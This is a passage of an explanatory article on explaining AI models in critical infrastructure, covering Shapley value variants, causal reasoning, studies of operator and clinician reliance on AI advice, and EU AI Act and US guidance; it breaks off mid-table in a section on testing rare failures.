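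Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models. They took the correct score to be an input's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, and the interventional scores came closer to it. But for a linear model, that product is the interventional score, so the test confirms that conditional scores measure something else, not that they are wrong for every purpose.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of ten inputs, but the conditional method also gave scores to the other seven. In a fairness audit, such a score could lead someone to conclude that a model uses a protected attribute when it does not.

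Sparse data also cause problems for the conditional version. Grid demand measured to the nearest megawatt may never repeat exactly. If every value in a case is unique, revealing any one input leaves only that case as a match. The first input revealed then gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every input the same score, regardless of how the model uses them. Software can avoid this by treating similar records as matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores depended on how similar the records had to be. They prefer a single explicit baseline, like the mild weekend in the earlier demand example.

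The interventional version has a different drawback, which is that it can combine inputs that never occur together. To explain a midnight forecast, the software may insert a solar ramp taken from midday. It may also combine the demand of a winter evening with the total generation of a summer night, a state in which the grid would already have collapsed. The model still produces an output for such a combination, but its training data contain no similar cases against which to check it. The scores can therefore depend on how the model responds to inputs it will never receive in service.

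Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values when inputs are dependent. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, warns that marginal ones can mislead when inputs are highly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that marginal values put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard but acknowledges that users normally have to approximate the distribution it requires. Kruse and colleagues used interventional (marginal) values for the grid. Southam and colleagues also used them for wind power, but acknowledge that unrealistic combinations of inputs may have biased their results.

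Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they report an experiment supporting each version. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by score, and reset them to the average one by one. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, so this is the version an applicant needs to change the model's decision.

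In the other experiment, they took real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The fitted model left out some of those 40 in favour of genes correlated with them. Conditional scores spread the credit more widely, so their ranking recovered more of the true causes. This could help a laboratory choose which genes to test, but the researchers could check the ranking only because they had chosen the 40 genes themselves.

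For grid operators, the interventional version seems better for finding faults in a forecasting model, if someone also checks whether the important combinations of input values could occur. The conditional version is more useful for identifying which measurements carry information about an outcome, including those the current model ignores.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a version that takes account of how the real quantities influence one another:

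v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The symbol "do" means that someone sets those quantities to the given values, instead of merely observing them. Other inputs then respond according to a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. (Janzing and colleagues use the same symbol, but apply it only to the numbers fed into the computer, so the other inputs do not respond.)

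The scores for the tiny model now depend on which diagram the user believes:

| Assumed diagram | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ → x₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₁ → x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁ ← hidden factor → x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |

If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal to 1, and the output follows. Under the other two diagrams, setting x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged.

Causal scores can make explanations more natural. Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared a day in October with one in December. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each. Interventional scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal scores also attributed them partly to the season, which influences temperature, and so reflected that 13°C is cool for October but mild for December.

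The user must supply at least a partial causal order. Where inputs have no clear order, the user must also decide whether they influence one another or share a hidden cause. The scores are reliable only if these assumptions are correct, and computing the scores does not test them.

### Why none of the scores identifies a real cause

Suppose the tiny model predicts whether the grid's frequency will dip, and it has always been right. The dips therefore happen exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. The records fit at least three explanations:

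| Real cause of the dips | Conditional scores (x₁, x₂) | Interventional scores (x₁, x₂) | How to prevent a dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | Change x₁ |
| x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | Change x₂ |
| A hidden factor behind both | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | Change the hidden factor |

The records, the model and the scores are the same in all three rows, but the right action differs. In the second row, the real cause of the dips has an interventional score of zero.

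Causal Shapley values do not solve this problem either. Suppose x₂ causes the dips, a hidden factor makes x₁ and x₂ equal, and the user correctly specifies how the inputs are related. x₂ still scores 0, because the model uses only x₁. The method accounts for causal relationships among the inputs, but it still explains the model's prediction rather than the dips themselves.

### How time of day could mislead an operator

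A confounder can mislead people even when the inputs are not perfectly correlated. The next table shows invented average deviations for 100 hours. The deviations are larger during the day and do not depend on the price.

| | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 20 mHz (40 hours) | 20 mHz (10 hours) |
| Day | 40 mHz (10 hours) | 40 mHz (40 hours) |

A model given only the price predicts 24 mHz when the price is low and 36 mHz when it is high, because most expensive hours are in the daytime. The overall average is 30 mHz, so a high price scores +6 mHz. The conditional and interventional scores are the same because the model has only one input.

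An operator might conclude from this score that lower prices would steady the grid. If the government then caps prices, the model will predict 24 mHz for every daytime hour, and the operator may buy less reserve, but the real deviations will still average 40 mHz. Like the asthma patients in the pneumonia records, the expensive hours differ from the others in a way the model does not account for.

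Adding the time of day as an input would correct this model, because the records include some cheap days and some expensive nights. If prices were always high by day and low at night, no attribution method could separate the effects of price and time of day using these records.

### What would support a causal claim

An analyst can sometimes estimate a causal effect from existing records by drawing a causal diagram and stating its assumptions. In the price example, time of day influences both price and deviations. If there is no other common cause, and deviations do not affect prices, the analyst can compare high and low prices separately by day and by night. The results are then averaged according to how common each period is:

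E[deviation | do(high price)] = ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30 mHz

The calculation for a low price also gives 30 mHz, so the estimated effect of price is zero, whereas the raw difference is 12 mHz. This estimate is correct only if the diagram is correct. For British gas plants, adjusting for the time of day would not be enough, because frequency also influences gas output.

Causal discovery software tries to infer the arrows in a causal diagram from data, often using the order of events. *Causal Discovery for Resiliency-Prioritized Transmission Expansion Planning in Power Systems* (2026) applied it to a simulated grid to find what contributed to a dangerous oscillation. The method assigned 34% of the responsibility to the generator's speed and an inverter's frequency before a line failed, and 63% afterward. A diagram drawn for normal operation may therefore be wrong after a failure, when operators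 most need it.

Physical simulation lets engineers change one thing and calculate what follows, even in conditions too dangerous to create. In the same study, the loss of one line caused a power source to stop supplying the grid. When the researchers simulated that loss of supply, the flow on a second line settled about 14% above its limit, so they predicted that the line would disconnect too. All the power would then have to go through the last line, which could not carry it. A list of scores would not reveal this chain of causes, though the simulation's result depends on the simulated grid behaving like the real one.

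The best evidence on regular frequency deviations comes from a natural experiment, in which researchers observe the effect of a change they did not make. Europe's shared day-ahead market moved from hourly to 15-minute trading blocks for deliveries from 1 October 2025, according to *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented* (2025), a notice from the Austrian power exchange EXAA. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the next three months in continental Europe with the same months of 2024.

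| Total time with a deviation of at least 75 mHz | October–December 2024 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 hertz | 2.23 hours | 0.61 hours |
| Below 50 hertz | 3.49 hours | 1.70 hours |

Other things also changed between the two years, and no part of the continental grid stayed on the old system for comparison. But the hourly and half-hourly swings shrank while the 15-minute ones grew. Shorter trading blocks would produce this pattern, and it is hard to see how milder weather or better reserves would. The evidence is weaker for the most extreme deviations, where the result depended on the measure used.

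The drop at 10 p.m. remained. Böttcher and colleagues think noise rules for wind farms are a plausible reason for it, which agrees with the earlier interpretation of the hour's SHAP score.

No attribution for the 2021 models could have identified the length of the trading blocks as a cause, because block length was not an input. The day-ahead market also used hourly blocks throughout the period, so a model could not have learned what would happen if the length changed. The high score for demand ramps was consistent with the right explanation, which people who understood the market had already found. Böttcher and colleagues credit earlier work by Weissbach and Welfonder with identifying block trading as a main cause and proposing 15-minute intervals.

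An experiment could settle the question about wind farms. On randomly chosen nights, grid operators could ask a large group of farms to spread their shutdown over the half hour before 10 p.m., then compare the drop in frequency with that on other nights. Choosing the nights at random would keep weather and season from biasing the comparison. Because continental Europe shares one frequency, the operators would have to compare nights rather than regions, and they would need enough farms to produce a measurable change.

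## Whether explanations help operators rely on AI correctly

An operator who reads an explanation still has to decide whether to follow the model's advice. Projects at working plants have mainly recorded which explanations operators want. Controlled experiments have measured how well people decide when given an explanation, but most of these experiments studied members of the public or clinicians, so their results may not fully apply to control rooms.

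### Predicting nitrate at a Norwegian wastewater plant

Veas, Norway's largest wastewater plant, serves about 640,000 people around Oslo and must remove 70% of the nitrogen from their wastewater. In a step called denitrification, the plant feeds methanol as a carbon source to bacteria that turn nitrate into nitrogen gas. Operators have to adjust the treatment continuously. The research institute SINTEF works with the plant, and in its article *Artificial intelligence can make the Oslofjord cleaner at lower cost*, a Veas project manager said the control systems were not precise enough.

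In an EU project that runs from 2024 to 2028, SINTEF and Veas are developing models that predict nitrogen removal for the plant's operators and engineers. According to the project's web page, SINTEF's *FAITH*, the models will enter controlled field trials when they are mature enough, and will then help adjust the treatment automatically under human oversight.

Bøhn, Eidnes and Jonassen (2024), in *Machine learning in wastewater treatment*, built early models from five and a half months of pilot reactor data. The models used inputs such as incoming nitrate, water temperature and methanol dose to estimate how much nitrate was leaving the reactor. The best model missed a sharp peak in nitrate after a dosing equipment fault stopped the methanol for four hours.

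The same fault had occurred three times in the training data, but the model had not learned how strongly nitrate depends on methanol. Bøhn and colleagues think this is because a formula normally set the methanol dose, based mostly on the incoming nitrate, so the dose rarely changed for any other reason in the training data.

If an operator had asked for an attribution during the fault, an accurate one would probably have given the missing methanol a low score, because the model hardly responded to it. An operator who took that score to describe the reactor rather than the model might have ignored the only thing that needed fixing.

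*Explanations for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure* (2025), a position paper by SINTEF and Veas staff, draws three lessons from the project. Explanations help more when they are targeted to their audience, they need to lead to action, and inaccurate ones have consequences. The methanol fault illustrates all three. A developer needs to know that the training data contained essentially one dosing strategy, whereas an operator needs to know that the methanol has stopped. Only the second explanation would lead someone to check the pump. An attribution can also be accurate about the model while misleading the operator about the reactor.

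### What operators in process industries wanted

EXPLAIN, a project with 15 partners in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands, studied explanations in eight industrial settings between 2022 and 2025. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, reports that operators think about a plant in terms of cause and effect, while attributions often reflect correlations. Operators also often fail to distinguish the model from the explanation. They could therefore reject a good forecast because its explanation seems strange, or accept a bad one because its explanation seems sensible.

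Operators at a German power plant tried a dashboard that explained anomalies in sensor readings. They rated attribution as its most helpful feature, because they could use it to direct a colleague to the right part of the plant. They also liked seeing what a signal should have looked like and comparing the anomaly with past ones, especially if the dashboard linked those to logbook entries about how staff had solved them. They wanted the system to raise alerts but leave decisions to them.

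These ratings show that operators wanted help finding faults, but not that the dashboard directed them to the faulty component. In the tests by Fung and colleagues, the component at the top of the list was usually the wrong one.

Preferences also varied with the design. In a mining prototype, operators found plots of current sensor readings more useful than a list of available models. Some had trouble understanding the bands that showed the forecast's uncertainty, and the display of similar past situations could be confusing because it drew old trends over current data. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype on site with five operators. The operators preferred to have attributions together with counterfactual explanations, which show how a different input would change the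 model's output.

### When people could read the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants in total estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The two-input and eight-input versions made almost the same predictions, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the screen presented the model.

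In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input model and its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without coefficients. On ordinary flats, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's predicted price.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this coefficient corrected the estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

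The researchers suspected that participants missed the odd layout because the coefficients overloaded them with information. Two further experiments support this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When an on-screen note pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

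This is compatible with Rudin's case for readable models. The doctors who found the asthma error were experts checking a model for mistakes before anyone used it, whereas the participants here were members of the public pricing one flat after another. For an operator who also has to make one decision after another, a short warning that the methanol has stopped may be more useful than a complete account of how the model weighs its ten inputs.

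### Explanations and wrong advice

Many earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. However, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will tend to improve their results, even if they never think about the explanation.

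Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a written argument for the AI's answer to the test question.

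The AI's advice helped on all three tasks, but explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than confidence scores alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a saliency map.

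| Average accuracy | Alone | With the AI's advice | With advice and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In neither row is the difference between the last two columns statistically significant.

The averages for the reviews and test questions combine two opposite effects. Explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made them less accurate on the beer reviews and test questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less for book reviews because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

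Even arguments and highlights by human experts produced no significant gain. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. To do better, they would have needed to know the right answer when they rejected the AI's, and to notice mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

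Clinicians had similar difficulty with a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image-based explanations would help clinicians when an AI was systematically biased. As The Hospitalist reported, the study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

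A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4% over the clinicians' baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent the drop, according to a summary of the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better tools to explain a model's decisions to clinicians. Such tools may help, but the results with expert explanations give reason to doubt they will be enough. A hospital would do better to find the bias before clinicians see the predictions, for example by comparing the model's errors across groups of patients.

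Some studies cannot detect this kind of harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so a person who accepted everything would get a perfect score. An evaluation for a control room needs to include wrong advice, and preferably misleading explanations too. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested misleading explanations in ten cases by shuffling the scores among the inputs and showing clinicians the result without telling them it was faulty.

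### When checking is worth the effort

The most encouraging results come from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They define overreliance as agreeing with an AI when it is wrong, and argue that it is partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the risk of accepting it. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gave people little reason to check.

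Participants in one set of five studies had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the first study, with 340 people, explanations did not change overreliance on the AI when the mazes were easy, but reduced it as the mazes got harder. In later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand, and overreliance also fell when participants earned more money for a correct answer.

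A simplified version of the argument can be written as a formula. Let c be the time it takes to check the advice, p the chance that the advice is wrong, and L the time lost if a mistake gets through. If checking catches every mistake, it saves time on average when

c < p × L

Suppose the AI is wrong in one case in ten. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

| | Time to check (c) | Loss from a mistake (L) | Average loss without checking (p × L) | Worth checking? |
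|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 minutes | No |
| Long explanation | 8 minutes | 1 hour | 6 minutes | No |
| Explanation that is quick to check | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 6 minutes | Yes |
| No explanation, higher stakes | 10 minutes | 3 hours | 18 minutes | Yes |

If the AI improves to one mistake in a hundred cases, the average loss in the third row falls to 36 seconds. Even a three-minute check then takes more time than it saves on average, so the operator has less reason to look for mistakes as they become rarer. A utility that needs its staff to catch the remaining mistakes has to make checking very quick, or require it for the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage.

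Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers tried to make people think more about an AI's advice, for example by making them wait before they saw its explanation. People accepted less wrong advice, but also less correct advice.

Many attributions do not make advice easier to check. Shapley values, for example, add up whether a forecast is right or wrong, so an operator cannot use the sum to check a forecast of tomorrow's demand. Attribution is more useful for explaining an alarm, because it identifies a component whose readings the operator can inspect. This may be why the power-plant operators rated it so highly.

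### Developers and operators

The developers at Veas could investigate the missed nitrate peak for as long as they needed. They looked through all the inputs, found the gap in the methanol supply and compared it with the training data. They also trained models on all 1,024 combinations of the ten inputs. Models that used temperature did worse on the test data on average. The training data ran from autumn into winter, but the test data came from February, when the water was about 4°C colder on average, so the temperature patterns the models had learned no longer held.

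The same work revealed a problem with the reactor, where the bacteria live on clay pellets. The team compared the models' mistakes with the plant's records and noticed that pellets had been floating to the surface and escaping through the outlet. Manual measurements confirmed that the volume of pellets had fallen from three cubic metres to one. The plant did not measure this volume routinely, so it was not among the models' inputs.

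Explanations are well suited to checking a model before release because a developer has time to test whether a surprising score points to a real fault. If it doesn't, the developer has lost only an afternoon. But having time doesn't ensure that faults are caught. When Adebayo and colleagues tested models with deliberately planted shortcuts, people judging whether a model was ready for release often failed to reject a faulty one.

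An operator usually cannot retrain a model or collect more data, and after an overload alarm on a power line, may not even have time to read the explanation. Other processes are slower. The Veas models forecast nitrate up to an hour ahead, and a process change in a paper-pulp digester can take several hours to show. Operators at a pulp mill can realistically compare the situation with past cases or explore counterfactuals, but these methods could be useless during a grid emergency.

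For urgent decisions, telling operators when conditions are unlike the model's training data would probably help more. In an early SINTEF project in rainy Trondheim, a model could not handle good weather because its training data contained none. A message that the training data contained no similar days would have given operators a reason to use their own judgement.

Developers have to prepare such warnings in advance. Bøhn and colleagues suggest modifying the Veas model to detect when the methanol dose departs from the usual formula. This would give operators a signal they could use immediately, based on what the researchers learned from days of analysis. The field trials could replay the dosing fault among ordinary cases to test whether operators respond to the signal correctly.

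### When more trust is a bad result

The evidence that explanations build trust is mixed, though companies often promote them for that purpose. In the first flat-price experiment, people's confidence in the two-input model with visible coefficients was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than in the eight-input model without them. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. Neither experiment found a difference between the two groups in how closely they followed the model on ordinary flats.

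Trust can also grow without explanations. At a treatment plant in Pima County, Arizona, a model recommends how much chlorine to use for disinfection. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* reports that operators follow its advice nearly 100% of the time, and that the plant uses 49% less disinfectant and has met all its permit conditions. The article says operators trust the model because it uses the plant's own history. The permit record suggests that the advice has been good, but the near-100% acceptance rate does not show whether operators would notice if the model recommended the wrong dose.

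The explanations people like are not necessarily the ones that help them. In Bansal and colleagues' study of beer reviews, 53% of participants found the experts' explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's, but there was no significant difference in accuracy. In the experiment that made people wait, participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A utility that chooses an explanation tool by asking staff which one they trust could therefore pick one that helps them less.

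More trust is harmful if the model is poor. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence and machine learning in predicting wastewater treatment* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to models for four treatment plants in Wisconsin and concluded that the explanations can help operators trust the models' outputs. At the Monroe plant, however, the models had a negative R² on test data for every target except phosphorus, meaning that always predicting the average of the test data would have been more accurate. The paper describes the relationships in the explanations as physically and chemically sensible, which could lead operators to trust predictions they should ignore.

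Even when a model is good, explanations that make operators more willing to accept its recommendations may help or harm. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and explanations make operators more willing to accept the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
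| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 78 | 84 |

With explanations, operators accept nine more right recommendations but also three more wrong ones. That is six more correct decisions overall, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would show an improvement. But the explanations make the plant worse off if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than three times as much damage as rejecting a right one. That could easily be the case if accepting a wrong recommendation cuts off a hospital's power and rejecting a right one only delays some maintenance.

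## What laws and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of some AI systems used in infrastructure to make the outputs interpretable to the organisations that use them. American guidance on the same subject is voluntary, and neither the Act nor the guidance requires attribution.

The Act's high-risk rules for critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley says the main reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance.

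An operator that buys a system before December 2027 may never have to meet these rules. They will cover older systems only if someone significantly changes the design after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

### Which systems are high-risk

For critical infrastructure such as electricity, water and road traffic, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers only safety components. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two ways for a system to count as a safety component:

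- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or
- its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

A system that serves only efficiency, convenience or performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) adds that the supplier determines the intended purpose. Suppliers therefore have some say over the first test, which concerns purpose, but the second depends on what would happen if the system failed.

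The next table applies these tests to some hypothetical systems. Regulators may classify them differently.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that warns of dangerous water pressure | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Model that sets the chlorine dose for drinking water | Probably | A wrong dose could make people ill |
| Demand forecast used only to buy electricity cheaply | Probably not | It serves efficiency |
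| Demand forecast used to decide how much reserve the grid holds | Unclear | A large error could contribute to a blackout |
| Detector used only to spot network intrusions | Probably not | The Act's original preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |

The last row is awkward, because intrusion detectors provided some of the clearest examples of models with near-perfect test scores that had learned artefacts.

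A supplier can also argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The supplier must document that assessment and register the system. Cooley reports that the Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement and that Parliament and the Council refused.

Medical image classifiers come under the Act's high-risk rules through EU medical-device law. If that law requires an outside body to assess a classifier, the high-risk rules apply to it from 2 August 2028.

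### Interpreting outputs and overseeing the system

Under Article 13, suppliers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and describe any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

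Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supplier must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice
- interpret the output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available
- disregard or reverse the output
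- stop the system in a safe state.

*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) argues that the Act relies on documentation and human oversight, and neither requires explainable-AI techniques nor bans black-box models. The paper discusses the draft law, but the present text supports its reading. Article 13 mentions explanatory information only "where applicable", and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers might take into account.

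A supplier could therefore comply without attribution, and sometimes this would serve operators better. The Norwegian nitrate model, for example, missed a peak when the methanol supply failed. If it were a high-risk system, Article 13 would require the supplier to describe foreseeable circumstances that make it less accurate. The instructions could have warned that the training data included almost no cases where the methanol dose departed from its usual formula, which would have been more informative for operators than a SHAP chart.

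The weakness of this approach is that the Act does not define how much transparency is sufficient, though the delayed standards may settle that. It is also doubtful whether making overseers aware of over-reliance will do much to prevent it, because people in experiments often accepted wrong advice even when given an explanation.

Other articles deal with faults that attribution tends to miss. Article 10 requires suppliers to state their assumptions about what the training data measure and to examine the data for bias. The developers of the health-care allocation model would have had to write down that medical spending represents the need for care, and a reviewer could have challenged that assumption. Article 10 also singles out cases where a model's outputs influence its future inputs. That could happen if a utility inspected only the transformers its model flagged and then retrained the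 model on the results.

Checking for bias often requires data that companies may not hold, such as ethnicity. The 2026 amendments allow more organisations, including those that only use an AI system, to process such data when strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendments permit this but do not oblige anyone to look for bias.

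### No individual right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. It covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists but excludes critical infrastructure.

If a network company used AI to decide which districts lose power during a shortage, a resident who depends on a home ventilator could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation. The article excludes infrastructure systems, perhaps on the assumption that they make decisions about equipment rather than people. That is often true of a pressure monitor, but not of rationing or the order of repairs, where the Tallahassee data showed large differences between neighbourhoods.

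Even where the right exists, the organisation has to explain only the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If it refused a loan, it might tell the applicant that a model produced a credit score, that an employee reviewed it, and that existing debts were the main reason for refusal. An attribution could help identify that reason, but the applicant would have no right to see the attribution scores.

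### Guidance in the United States

The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary. Its main table lists lack of explainability as one of ten risks, alongside poor data, models that become less accurate over time, and false alarms that distract operators. For lack of explainability, the table refers readers to the document's advice on staff training and monitoring.

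CISA's training advice includes asking for AI outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached its decision, and teaching staff to check those outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Operators can make these checks without understanding the model. Most of CISA's advice does not depend on explanation tools, which makes sense because CISA considers it an open question whether they are adequate for operational technology.

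NIST is preparing more detailed guidance for critical infrastructure, a profile that will adapt its general framework for managing AI risk, as Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note*. They list explainability among the sector's stringent requirements, along with deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, where a system under stress loses functions gradually instead of collapsing. They also call for rigorous testing.

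In their examples, a diagnostic assistant would give traceable, auditable reasons for its recommendations, and a plant-monitoring system would watch for conditions outside the range in which engineers had verified it. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. The general framework is under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

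In 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. Unlike NERC's reliability standards, the white paper is not mandatory. The American Public Power Association reports that the paper links interest in AI to the growing complexity of the grid.

In 2026 the research institute EPRI launched SAFERai.power, which T&D World describes as a common framework for deciding whether an AI application is ready for grid operations. It will produce a catalogue of risks and failure modes, templates for suppliers and utilities to document the evidence about a system, and an open-source assessment toolkit. Its five priorities are explainability, safety, accountability, fairness and reliability. The founding members include NERC, many utilities, and Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products. How useful the templates are will depend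 on whether they require results that could count against a supplier, such as results from tests at a plant that provided no training data.

### The case for reasons that people can inspect

These documents reflect a disagreement about what justifies relying on a model. Some engineers and researchers think responsible use requires reasons that people can examine. Tirupati and Fu called explainable AI essential for the Texas grid, and Rudin goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions need models that people can read directly.

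The pneumonia model is good evidence for this view, because it would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Doctors saw the danger only because they could read the asthma rule.

The reasons for a model's decision also matter when the decision harms someone, for example by cutting power to a hospital during rationing, and when engineers have to repair a model that has failed.

For critical infrastructure, perhaps the most important argument for readable models is that engineers can see how they would behave in conditions nobody has tested. If engineers can read how a model treats temperature, they can see what it would predict at −30°C without waiting for a night that cold. An attribution for a mild day's forecast doesn't give them that information.

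### The case for relying on tests

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that medicine has never required an explanation of how a treatment works before allowing its use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because experience and trials showed that the drugs helped. However, plausible theories about how the body works have led doctors to recommend treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that regulators should require evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific task, and restrict its use to that task.

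In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue more directly that clinicians cannot reliably use current methods to decide whether to trust an individual prediction. Clinicians who see a heatmap tend to assume that the model responded to whatever a doctor would have looked for in the highlighted area, so the heatmap reassures them without giving evidence that the prediction is right. Ghassemi and colleagues would prefer thorough validation in varied groups of patients, with explanations kept mainly for developers and auditors who are looking for faults.

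Much of the evidence since then supports what Ghassemi and colleagues argued about attributions. The scores cannot prove that a model is accurate, uses no shortcuts, or was trained to predict the right thing.

London's comparison with drugs is less convincing. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas most tests of AI measure how well a model predicts outcomes in existing records. The pneumonia model would have passed a test against existing records. To test it as London's argument requires, researchers would have to compare how patients fared with and without the model's advice, and stop the trial if people with asthma began to die.

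Unlike a drug, which stays the same after its trial, a model may be retrained after testing. ERCOT retrains its main demand forecast every day, so the model in use is never quite the one that anyone tested. When a model changes this often, engineers have to validate the retraining procedure and run automatic checks on each new version.

### What testing cannot cover

Tests provide little evidence about rare events, and a short calculation shows how little. Suppose a system has a chance p of failing in each emergency, and emergencies are independent. The chance that it handles n of them without a failure is

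(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly 3/p cases without a failure. A system that fails at rate p would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all.

| Failure rate to rule out | Emergencies without a failure | Time needed at two emergencies a year |
|---|---|---|
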